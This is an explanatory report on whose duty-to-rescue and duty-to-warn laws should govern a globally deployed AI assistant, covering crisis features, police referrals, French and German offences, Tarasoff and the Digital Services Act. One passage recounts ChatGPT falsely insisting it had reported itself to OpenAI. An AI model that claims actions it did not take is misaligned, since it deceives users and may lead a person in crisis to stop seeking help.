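# Whose duty-to-rescue rules should a globally deployed AI assistant follow?

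## What a duty to rescue is and what an AI assistant can do in an emergency

A duty to rescue is a legal duty to help a person in danger, or to call for help, even if one did not cause the danger. Some countries fine or imprison people who ignore it. Others impose no general duty, so a stranger there can walk past a dying man without breaking any law. Courts and legislatures developed these rules for people who were physically near each other, such as a swimmer in trouble and someone on the beach.

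Duty-to-rescue laws were not written with AI assistants in mind. People in nearly every country now describe emergencies to the same few products. Someone writes that he has swallowed a box of pills, or that the man next door is beating his wife, and the assistant answers within seconds. The companies that make and sell these assistants must decide in advance how the assistant will respond and whether to alert anyone else. Because rescue law differs between countries, they must also decide whose rules to follow.

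### Harming and failing to help

Lawyers and philosophers usually explain the duty to rescue using the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who pushed the child in has harmed the child, and any legal system will punish that. A passer-by who had nothing to do with the fall and could wade in at no risk, but walks on, has failed to act, which is called an omission. The law punishes an omission, or requires compensation for it, only where there was a duty to act. Parents and on-duty lifeguards have such a duty almost everywhere. Someone who knocked the child in by accident usually has one too, but legal systems disagree about whether a stranger does.

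Much of the disagreement is between common-law and civil-law systems. Common-law systems began in England, spread to most English-speaking countries, and rely heavily on judges' past decisions. They generally don't require people to rescue strangers. Civil-law systems, which prevail in continental Europe, Latin America and much of Africa, are based on written codes, many of which make it a crime to do nothing when someone is in danger. The duty is usually modest. Rescuers need not risk their own lives, and a phone call is often enough. Both families have exceptions. For example, a few American states require bystanders to call for help.

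Three other rules are related to the duty to rescue. A duty to warn requires someone to alert a threatened person, or someone who can protect that person, to a danger posed by another. For example, a therapist whose patient describes a plan to kill his ex-wife may have to warn her. A duty to report requires someone to tell the police or another authority about a danger or a planned crime. Good Samaritan protection shields people who help from being sued for their mistakes, but it doesn't require anyone to help. It is easy to confuse with the duty to rescue because people call both kinds of statute "Good Samaritan laws".

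The pond example fits an AI assistant badly. The assistant cannot wade in, and its only evidence is what the user types, which may be a joke or a scene from a novel. It may also be the only place where the user has mentioned the danger. If the assistant supplies instructions for suicide, it contributes to the death, and the company is then more like someone who pushed the person in than someone who walked past. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold such instructions. Withholding them avoids doing harm, but a duty to rescue concerns what the assistant or the company should do beyond that.

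### The parties

The person in danger may be the user (the person typing) or someone on another continent. The user may also be the source of the danger, as when a man describes how he will kill somebody.

The developer trains the model and sets its basic rules, and the deployer offers the assistant to users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but many apps run on a model rented from a separate developer. In that case, the developer has shaped how the model replies to a request for help in an emergency. The deployer has the user's account, perhaps including a phone number, and can add its own instructions to the developer's rules. The model is not a legal person, so any legal duty would have to fall on one of the companies or on the people who work there.

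### Five levels of response

The responses open to an assistant or its company run from a line of text on the screen to a police car at the door:

1. Give safety information. A user writes that the kitchen smells of gas, and the reply tells him to touch no switches and leave the flat.
2. Direct the user to emergency or crisis services. A user with crushing chest pain gets the local ambulance number and a plea to ring it now.
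3. Interrupt and hand over to a human. The ordinary chat stops, and a counsellor takes over.
4. Contact someone the user has named. The user's sister gets a text message asking her to check in.
5. Notify the police or emergency services. Company staff pass on a user's plan to shoot a colleague.

Levels 1 and 2 require only words, so the model can carry them out within the conversation. OpenAI's example of level 1 is a user who says he can drive day and night because two nights without sleep have shown him that he is invincible. OpenAI wanted the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and to recommend rest before anything else. At level 2, the response already depends on the user's location. As of August 2025, ChatGPT referred suicidal users to the 988 hotline in the United States, the charity Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere.

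Even these two levels do not always work. OpenAI admitted in the same post that its safeguards could weaken over a long exchange. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when the user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 model gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The company chose hard cases on purpose, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower. The clinicians who graded responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that experts do not fully agree on what a good answer looks like.

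Level 3, which combines interrupting the chat with connecting the user to a human, is only partly in place. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but that this would take time. Without a human to turn to, a user in danger whose chat stops may be worse off than before.

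Levels 4 and 5 need company staff or systems outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes level 4 most clearly. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in with the user. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The feature is worldwide but has a local exception for the contact's minimum age, which is 18 in general and 19 in South Korea.

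All of this depends on the user having set up the feature beforehand. Chatterjee (2026), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warned that someone in crisis might find the setup difficult.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts, which outsiders have tested. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters. The testers conceded that some accounts had not been linked for long enough, but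 said that others had been and still produced no timely alert. They also found that the chatbot did not consistently suggest a crisis line, which is a failure at level 2.

Level 5 has a high threshold and applies mainly to danger to others. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it tells the police when a chat points to a believable threat that a user will soon hurt someone else. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For teenagers, however, the company said it might notify law enforcement if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent, according to the news report *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply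 this year*.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, or how many led to arrests. OpenAI cited the case of a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

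*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, by the Korean journalist 박 (2026), describes a similar route inside the United States. A man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida, and he later pleaded guilty. In both cases the company reported first to an agency of its own country, wherever the user was.

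Other developers have published less. In the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counted two conversations that Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, voluntarily reported to the police within six weeks, and found no published threshold for either report.

The split between model and staff is partly a design choice. Many assistants can now operate other software, and a deployer could connect one to a telephone line and let it raise the alarm by itself. OpenAI puts people in between. A model without such a connection can still generate a false claim that it has raised the alarm. Winsome Marketing, quoting the magazine Fortune, recounted a conversation in which ChatGPT insisted that it had reported itself to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had not done so. A former OpenAI employee named Adler, who knew that ChatGPT lacked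 this ability, found the claim so convincing that he wondered whether he was mistaken. A frightened user is even less likely to see through such a claim, and might stop looking for help.

### How often this happens

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put this at 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, some of whom are also in the first group. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can change the numbers a lot. The estimates also cover only one company's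 product and don't count users who write about somebody else's emergency.

Detection is harder because these cases are rare. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a system flagged 90% of the users in that 0.15% and 1% of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so roughly seven in eight flags would be false.

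False alarms hardly matter at level 2, because an unneeded helpline number does very little harm. At level 5, the same error rate would send the police to millions of people who were in no danger. Human reviewers are meant to filter out the false alarms, but they read slowly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. So a rule that sounds reasonable for one conversation ("if someone may die, call an ambulance") has very different effects when a company applies it to hundreds of millions of users.

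### A student, a friend and five places

A student from Montréal who is staying in Texas might tell an AI assistant that her friend in Lyon has taken an overdose and begged her to call nobody. An Irish company might run the app she is using, with a model from a Californian developer.

The student is the user, but the person in danger is the friend, who has never opened the app, agreed to its terms or named a contact in it. France and Québec require bystanders to help a person whose life is in peril, while Texas, California and Ireland impose no general duty to help a stranger. If the app picks a helpline by the location of the student's phone, it will show an American one. Procedures like OpenAI's would not cover this case even if both companies copied them, because Trusted Contact deals with users who may harm themselves, the police referrals deal with users who may harm others, and the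 student is doing neither.

If the friend died and her family sued, the court hearing the case (the forum) would have to decide which country's law governed the dispute. It would follow rules called choice of law, which might lead it to apply another country's law. The companies cannot wait for that decision, though, because the assistant has to answer the student now.

The assistant could follow the law where the user is, in this case Texas. It could follow the law where the company is, which means Ireland for the deployer and California for the developer. Or it could follow a universal minimum, a basic level of help it gives everywhere, regardless of local law or the deployer's instructions.

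## How rescue laws differ between countries and whether they reach an AI company

Choosing between the law where the user is and the law where the company is matters only if the two laws differ and at least one binds the company. Rescue laws do differ, with maximum penalties ranging from a $100 fine in Vermont to five years in prison in France. It is harder to say whether any of them binds a company that runs a chatbot.

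### What the statutes require

Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code contains two offences. One is deliberately failing to prevent a serious crime, or a lesser offence against someone's bodily integrity, when one could do so by acting at once and without risk to oneself or others. The other is deliberately failing to help a person in danger when one could do so without such risk, either by acting oneself or by calling for help. Each carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

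A French government guide, Service-Public's *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?*, explains that the danger may come from a third party, the witness or the person in danger, and that great psychological distress can count as danger. In the guide's examples, a metro passenger who sees a man rubbing himself against a woman and alerts nobody can be prosecuted, but a driver who calls the emergency services without entering a fast river to reach a trapped woman can't be prosecuted.

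In France, phoning for help is not always enough, even though the rescue law mentions it as an alternative to helping in person. An official answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cites a 2013 ruling by the Cour de cassation, the highest criminal court, that a bystander must do both if the situation requires it. So someone who calls an ambulance but refuses to press on a wound when he could do so safely may still be guilty.

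Germany's section 323c is milder. It covers accidents, common danger and emergencies, and requires only necessary help that can reasonably be expected of the person. In 2016 an elderly man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and several customers stepped around him to use the cash machines. They later said they thought he was a homeless man sleeping. The court did not accept this and imposed fines of €2,400 to €3,600, according to Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*.

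Québec's 1975 human rights charter gives every human being whose life is in peril a right to assistance, and obliges everyone else to provide it, in person or by calling for aid. Nobody goes to prison for ignoring this duty, but the victim can sue. Klotz, in *Le droit au secours dans la province du Québec*, called the provision unique in North America. That is a fair description of the right to be rescued, but Vermont had imposed a duty to help a few years earlier.

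Duty-to-rescue laws are also common outside Europe and North America. Article 98 of Turkey's Penal Code, which Lewik gives in English, punishes people who neither help someone incapable of caring for himself nor notify the authorities. Brazil has a similar offence. Tunisia's penal code at first required help only in disasters, calamities and riots, and a later law extended the duty to anyone in danger.

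| Law | Who must help | What danger counts | Is calling for help enough? | Exception for risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Penal Code art. 223-6 | Anyone | A person in danger, or a crime that one could prevent | Often, but courts may require personal help too | Risk to the helper or others | 5 years and €75,000; 7 years and €100,000 for young victims |
| Germany, Criminal Code § 323c | Anyone | Accident, common danger or emergency | If no other help is necessary | Substantial danger, or a clash with other important duties | 1 year or a fine |
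| Québec, Charter s. 2 | Every person | Danger to life | Yes | Danger to the helper or a third person, or another valid reason | None; the victim can claim damages |
| Vermont, title 12 § 519 | Anyone who knows of the danger | Grave physical harm | If it is reasonable assistance | Danger to the helper, or a clash with important duties to others | $100 fine |
| Minnesota, § 604A.01 | Anyone at the scene who knows of the danger | Grave physical harm | It can be | Danger to the helper or others | $300 fine |
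| Turkey, Penal Code art. 98 | Anyone, depending on position and circumstances | A person who cannot care for himself because of age, illness, injury or another reason | Yes, if immediate | None stated | 1 year or a fine; 3 years if the person dies |
| Brazil, Penal Code art. 135 | Anyone | A lost or abandoned child, a helpless injured or disabled person, or grave and imminent danger | Yes, at least if direct help is risky | Personal risk | 6 months or a fine; triple if the person dies |

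Small differences in wording can determine whether a rescue law applies to a helper who is somewhere else. Minnesota's duty applies only at the scene, which excludes any company that learns of an emergency through a chat window. Vermont's duty depends on knowing about the emergency and does not require being at the scene. Turkey's law protects people who cannot look after themselves, so it may not cover a healthy adult whose neighbour is threatening her, whereas French law clearly would.

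### The common-law rule and its exceptions

The common law imposes no general duty to rescue. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, applies this rule even when a shout or a phone call would save someone.

Courts make exceptions, as in *Horsley v MacLaren*, a Canadian case from the early 1970s. A guest named Matthews fell from MacLaren's cabin cruiser into the cold water of Lake Ontario. MacLaren reversed towards him, although the recommended method was to approach bow first. Another guest, Horsley, dived in to help, and both he and Matthews died. Horsley's family sued, arguing that MacLaren's poor handling of the boat had led Horsley to jump. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a boat owner has a duty to try to rescue his guests, but found by three to two that MacLaren's mistakes were errors of judgment in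 an emergency, not negligence. MacLaren's duty, which a stranger on another boat would not have had, required only reasonable care.

The exception there was a special relationship. Railways have similar duties towards passengers, hotels towards guests and schools towards pupils, and in the *Tarasoff* case California's highest court used the idea to impose a duty on therapists. Someone who created the danger must also help, even if he caused it innocently. Someone who has begun to help must not carelessly leave the person worse off, because other people rely on him. Bystanders who see a man wading towards a drowning child may stay on the bank, and if he turns back halfway, the child has lost the help they would have given.

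An AI company could fall under any of the three exceptions. Its users are customers, but an app's customers are not normally in the company's care the way passengers on a boat are. The user has a stronger argument if the company markets the product as a companion or counsellor. The exception for people who created the danger covers a company whose assistant has encouraged a suicide or explained a method.

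The exception for people who have begun to help applies to companies that try to help. Suppose a man in Texas names his sister under OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature. She stops ringing him every evening because she expects an alert, and no alert comes. Even in Texas, the family could argue that OpenAI took on the task and that the sister relied on it. A company without such a feature would not face this claim. A model's false statement that it has called an ambulance creates the same kind of reliance and is harder to excuse.

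South African courts use a broader test. In *Minister of Police v Ewels* (1975), an off-duty policeman assaulted a man inside a police station while other officers looked on. The country's highest court of appeal held that a failure to act is wrongful if it arouses moral indignation and the legal convictions of the community also require that it be treated as wrongful and the victim be compensated. The minister was liable because it was the officers' job to stop the assault and they could have done so.

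That test could cover an AI company without a new statute, since it doesn't depend on a fixed list of relationships. But a judge would have to decide what South Africans now expect of a foreign company that has read a message about an overdose. Unlike such a company, the officers in *Ewels* held public office and were in the room. The case would give little help to a developer that wants to know its duties in advance.

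### The argument over punishing omissions

The argument for a general duty to rescue starts with cases where rescue is easy. A passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond and suffer only wet trousers. If the burden is trivial and nobody else can help in time, it is hard to see how the passer-by could justify doing nothing.

The main objection to a duty to rescue is that it restricts liberty. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), the American legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that people should be liable for harm they cause, and a bystander hasn't caused the child's fall. Forcing him to help takes his time and effort for another person's benefit. Epstein also questioned where the duty would stop. Suppose a charity asks a man for $10, which he would hardly miss, to save a starving child abroad. If a small cost and a large benefit are enough to create a duty, the law should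 make him pay, and pay again for the next child.

Thomas Macaulay raised a similar difficulty in the 1830s while drafting a penal code for India. He did not think the law should treat a surgeon as a murderer for refusing to travel many hundreds of miles from Calcutta to Meerut to perform an operation, even if no other surgeon in India could do it. Macaulay could not find a principle that would punish clear cases of cruelty without also punishing the surgeon.

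In *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980), the Canadian legal theorist Ernest Weinrib argued for a duty that arises only in an emergency and only if the rescue involves no real inconvenience. World hunger is a permanent condition with many possible donors, so it falls to governments and taxes, while a child drowning in a pond needs help from one particular person now. Weinrib also answered the objection that a duty to rescue restricts liberty. The common law usually leaves people free to refuse someone a benefit because that person can buy it elsewhere or negotiate a price. A drowning man can do neither, and courts already refuse to enforce an extortionate price for a rescue, so the rest of the law gives little protection to the freedom to let him drown.

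Weinrib's limits work well for a bystander, who may meet one drowning child in a lifetime, but less well for a company that meets emergencies all day. In the earlier example, a detector applied to 800 million weekly users flagged about nine million people, most of them wrongly. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers, so the policy as a whole would not be easy even though each rescue would be. But giving a sentence of safety advice or the right emergency number takes almost no work, however many people receive it. The argument from easy rescue therefore supports levels 1 and 2 very strongly, and gets weaker as the response requires more staff.

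The liberty objection also changes. A company's freedom to ignore a dying customer matters little, but the user's freedom matters more. Unlike the rescue of a drowning child, a rescue at level 5 means that a stranger reads a private conversation and sends the police to someone's home.

Both sides of the debate over rescue laws often assume that failures to rescue are common enough to need a law. The American law professor David Hyman checked this in *Rescue Without Law* (2006) by collecting documented rescues and non-rescues in the United States. His sources included records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, which gives medals to civilians who risk their lives for others. He found an average of 1.6 documented cases a year of someone failing to carry out an easy rescue. He also found at least 946 rescues a year without serious risk and 243 dangerous ones, or roughly 740 rescues for every failure.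 At least 65 times as many Americans died trying to rescue someone as died because nobody tried. Hyman concluded that Americans readily rescue each other without a law, even when no statute would require it.

The ratio of rescues to documented failures to rescue probably overstates how often people help. Rescuers get medals and newspaper stories, while a man who sees a body in a canal and keeps walking leaves no record unless somebody catches him. Still, there would have to be hundreds of times more failures than the documented number to equal the number of rescues.

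The finding doesn't carry over to AI companies very well. Hyman's rescuers could see the person in danger, and many acted within seconds on an impulse that a company does not have. A company follows rules that someone wrote months earlier, so there is less reason to trust it to do the right thing unprompted. It also keeps logs, which will usually show when an assistant ignored a plea for help. Courts may therefore see far more documented failures from chatbots than Hyman could find among 300 million people.

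### The Kick inquiry

The closest real case to a prosecution of an AI company for failing to rescue someone concerns Kick, an Australian live-streaming platform. Raphaël Graven, a 46-year-old Frenchman who called himself Jean Pormanove, died on 18 August 2025 during a broadcast that had lasted around 300 hours. For months, other men had hit and humiliated him on camera while viewers paid to see more. A Paris court later noted that Kick had known of problematic content on the channel since at least December 2024 (Blocman, 2026, *Death of live streamer on kick.com*).

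The Paris prosecutor, Beccuau (2025), first announced a preliminary inquiry under article 323-3-2 of the Penal Code, which deals with illicit online platforms, rather than under the rescue offence. Article 323-3-2 carries up to ten years in prison and a €1 million fine for an organised group. The inquiry also covered whether Kick had complied with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to tell the authorities about certain risks to life or safety.

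The prosecutor added the rescue offence five months later, on 27 January 2026, when she opened a full judicial investigation of Kick and its managers (Beccuau, 2026). The listed offences include non-assistance to a person in danger and failure to prevent an offence against bodily integrity, which are the two parts of article 223-6. She also requested arrest warrants because the managers had not attended an interview on the agreed date. She suspected that Kick had financed the channel directly.

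By August 2026 Kick was under formal investigation and an arrest warrant was out for some of its officers (Landauro, 2026, *French men get suspended jail sentences over livestreamed death*, Reuters). On 5 August a court in Nice convicted two of the streamers of violence and incitement to hatred, and gave them suspended sentences of 18 months and two years. Prosecutors had not charged them with causing Graven's death, which seemed to be due to his poor health. That doesn't automatically clear Kick, because the French rescue offence is failing to help, whether or not anyone dies. But the prosecution must still prove that the person was in danger and that the accused knew it. Graven apparently died in his sleep, and he had told the police that he consented to the stunts.

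The French state also brought a civil case, with less success. On 19 December 2025, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) refused to block the whole Kick platform because the illegal material made up less than 1% of its content. It ordered Kick to keep the channel inaccessible from France and to remove any copies of the violent scenes it became aware of.

For AI companies, the change of legal basis matters most, because Article 223-6 applies to anyone, whatever the product, whereas Article 323-3-2 covers online platforms. Article 323-3-2 requires both a breach of certain platform rules and proof that the company knowingly let users deal in plainly illegal content. A private conversation about an overdose fits this badly, because the user isn't publishing or trading anything. Mullenex (2026), in *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code and applicability to online platforms*, found no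 successful prosecution under the article as of March 2026.

French prosecutors have also shown that they will pursue an AI developer. In May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office asked judges to place Elon Musk and companies including X AI, which makes the assistant Grok, under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). The alleged offences include sexual deepfakes and the denial of crimes against humanity, so the case concerns what a system produced rather than what a company failed to do, as a rescue case would.

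### Applying the French and German offences to an AI company

A prosecutor would first have to show that the user, or somebody the user described, was in danger. This should be fairly easy in France, where the danger may come from the person's own actions. Suicide is more complicated under German law. Lorenz (2019), in *Criminal Liability of Third Parties with Regard to Free-Responsible Suicide*, explains that suicide is not a crime in Germany, whether or not the person survives. In July 2019 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal of two doctors who had not tried to save patients who had freely chosen suicide. The court held that section 323c did not require the doctors to rescue patients against their known wishes. A chatbot company seldom knows that a user has freely chosen suicide, and a late-night message from a drunk nineteen-year-old is poor evidence of a settled decision.

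Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. Both offences require intent, so it is not enough that the company should have noticed. If software flags a conversation as a likely suicide attempt and the message waits in a queue until the next day, no person knows about that user until a reviewer reads it. A criminal court would not recognise the classifier's score as awareness.

Prosecutors could try to close the gap by looking at management. Under German law, someone who recognises a real possibility and accepts it acts with intent, and the customers in Essen were not excused by assuming that the man was asleep. A manager who knows that one flag in eight is genuine and leaves the queue unread over a weekend has arguably accepted that somebody in it may die. But the manager knows this only as a statistic, and both offences seem to require awareness of a particular emergency. A hospital director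 who knows that some patients will die on an understaffed ward is not normally guilty of failing to rescue each of them. Mullenex raises a similar uncertainty about whether repeated takedown notices would prove a platform's knowledge.

If the statistical argument fails, the law unfortunately exposes a company that employs reviewers to possible criminal liability, because their work gives it knowledge of the danger, while a company that reads nothing avoids that risk. The Kick case may show how far French judges will go in treating months of warnings as knowledge of the danger.

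Neither the French nor the German statute requires the helper to be at the scene, and France has convicted someone whose only contact with the victim was by telephone. In December 2017 Naomi Musenga, who was 22, rang the emergency medical service in Strasbourg with severe abdominal pain. The operator mocked her and told her to call a doctor herself, and Musenga died later that day. In 2024 a court gave the operator a one-year suspended sentence for non-assistance to a person in danger. Answering such calls was the operator's job, and she had heard Musenga's voice. But her distance from Musenga did not prevent a conviction, and a reviewer who reads a clear plea for help is in a similar position.

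National borders are a greater obstacle to applying rescue laws than distance is. French law treats an offence as committed in France if it was committed over an electronic network against someone who lives there. German law treats an omission as committed where the person should have acted, which for a reviewer in San Francisco could well be San Francisco.

The company's duty would depend on the condition of the person in danger. A user who can still use a phone may need only the right number and firm advice to ring it, which is level 2. If her messages have become confused and then stopped, someone else has to make the call. The 2013 French ruling supports this reading because it requires whatever combination of help the situation demands. However, the company may not know where she is, and nobody commits the offence by failing to do the impossible. That excuse is weaker if her account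 includes a phone number and a recent network address.

Privacy would probably not be a complete defence in France. According to Service-Public, the duty to help overrides even professional secrecy, so a psychologist who stays silent about a patient in danger can be prosecuted. A software company would presumably have no stronger claim to secrecy. OpenAI's 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police is therefore risky in France if the company applies it without exceptions. OpenAI could reduce the risk by calling an ambulance instead, since article 223-6 requires help but doesn't require that it come from the police.

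The two countries differ most on whether a company can commit the offence. France made this possible in 2001, in a law aimed at abusive cults. An Assemblée nationale report on that law lists article 223-7-1, which covers the rescue offence, among the provisions that extend criminal liability to legal persons. The maximum fine is €375,000, five times the maximum for individuals. But a company is guilty only if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. A night-shift reviewer who learns of an emergency is usually neither, so the reviewer's failure to act may not count as the company's. A prosecutor would look for a director who was told about the case, or who ordered staff never to call for help.

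German criminal law applies only to human beings, but the authorities can impose an administrative fine of up to €10 million on a company if a senior manager deliberately commits an offence that breaches the company's own duties. The duty to rescue falls on every passer-by, so it probably does not count as one of the company's own duties.

The model is not a legal person, so it has no duty to rescue under either law, and courts could not easily stretch the offences to cover it. juris' *Criminal Code* (1998), the official English translation of the German code, opens with the rule that there can be no punishment without a law, and French law has the same principle. If an assistant fails to help someone who is bleeding to death and no employee sees the exchange, quite possibly nobody has committed the rescue offence in either country. The company might still have to pay compensation under a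 separate claim for a defective product.

Individual reviewers face the greatest legal risk from these offences. A reviewer in Lyon might read that a user across town has swallowed a box of pills, and have her address on the screen. Closing the case without telling anyone would meet every element of article 223-6, and a company policy against calling for help would not be a defence.

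## Duties to warn or report when a user threatens others

Suppose the reviewer in Lyon opens the next conversation and reads that a user is going to shoot his business partner on Friday. The user is now the source of the danger, and the partner doesn't know about the conversation, so safety advice and helpline numbers won't reach him. Somebody has to tell him or the police, and many legal systems treat that as a separate duty from rescue. Some impose it even though they don't require a stranger to save a drowning child.

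### The Tarasoff case

In the United States, the duty to warn goes back to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court took the facts from the complaint by the victim's parents because it was deciding only whether their claim could go ahead.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, but he seemed rational, and they let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then ordered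 staff to destroy Moore's notes and do nothing more to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and killed her on 27 October, shortly after she returned.

The trial court dismissed the parents' case, but the Supreme Court revived it. It held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, warning someone who will pass it on, calling the police, or something else. Calling the police does not always satisfy the duty, since the court allowed a claim over the failure to warn Tarasoff even though Moore had called them.

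The hard part was explaining why the therapists owed a duty to Tarasoff, whom they had never treated. The court used the common law's exception for special relationships, which can be with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. It held that the therapists' relationship with their patient, Poddar, was enough. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar, so the court found that they owed Tarasoff no duty.

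The court relied on older cases in which a doctor's duties extended beyond the patient. For example, a doctor who carelessly misses a contagious disease can be liable to anyone the patient infects. The closest precedent was a 1967 federal case from North Dakota. The Veterans Administration had sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. The federal court held the agency liable even though it had no relationship with the wife.

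Psychiatric associations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that a therapist only needs the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a wrong prediction doesn't prove negligence. In this case the therapists had predicted the violence correctly. The court also thought that saving a life justified the risk of an unnecessary warning, since a warning harms a patient far less than locking him up. A second objection was that patients won't speak openly if their therapist might repeat what they say. The court accepted that confidentiality matters but gave more weight to the victim's safety.

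### How other states and later cases changed the duty

California soon narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The same court rejected the claim, largely because he had threatened no particular child. Under a 1985 statute, therapists can be liable for failing to predict or warn of a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Since 2013 the statute has described the duty as one to protect, which therapists can meet by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

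In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the American law professor Lior (2026) counted 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to disclose a threat but do not require it, and four that recognise no such duty.

In Texas, a therapist may be allowed to report a threat without being required to. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a patient told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather, and killed him about a month after leaving hospital. The Texas Supreme Court refused to impose a duty to warn. A state confidentiality statute allowed the psychiatrist to tell the police but not the family, so it prohibited the warning that California expects a therapist to give the victim.

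### Planned crimes in Germany and France

The American rules apply to therapists and a few similar professions, but section 138 of the German Criminal Code applies to everyone. Anyone who credibly learns that someone is planning or committing one of a list of serious crimes, while there is still time to prevent it, must tell the authorities or the threatened person. The maximum penalty for not doing so is five years in prison. The list includes murder, kidnapping, robbery and arson but not ordinary assault, so a user's plan to beat up his neighbour does not trigger the duty.

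Unlike the German rescue offence, Section 138 also punishes some carelessness. Someone who receives credible information about a planned murder and fails to report it through gross carelessness faces up to a year in prison. That could include a reviewer who takes a threat seriously, means to pass it on and forgets. Ignoring the draft of a crime novel would not be an offence, because nobody is planning a crime.

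German law partly excuses doctors, psychotherapists and lawyers from reporting a planned crime they hear about in confidence if they make serious efforts to stop it, but not if the plan is murder. Content reviewers have no such excuse for any crime on the list.

The French counterpart, article 434-1 of the Penal Code, punishes anyone who knows of a serious crime, such as murder or rape, and doesn't inform the judicial or administrative authorities while it is still possible to prevent or limit its effects. Warning the victim is enough in Germany but not in France. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. Close relatives and people bound by professional secrecy are largely exempt.

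Article 434-1 fits a crime in progress better than a plan nobody has started to carry out. The first half of article 223-6, on failing to prevent a serious crime, may cover more plans. For a company based abroad, both countries' reporting offences raise the same problems of knowledge and place as their rescue offences.

### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

European Union law places the duty to report on the company. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

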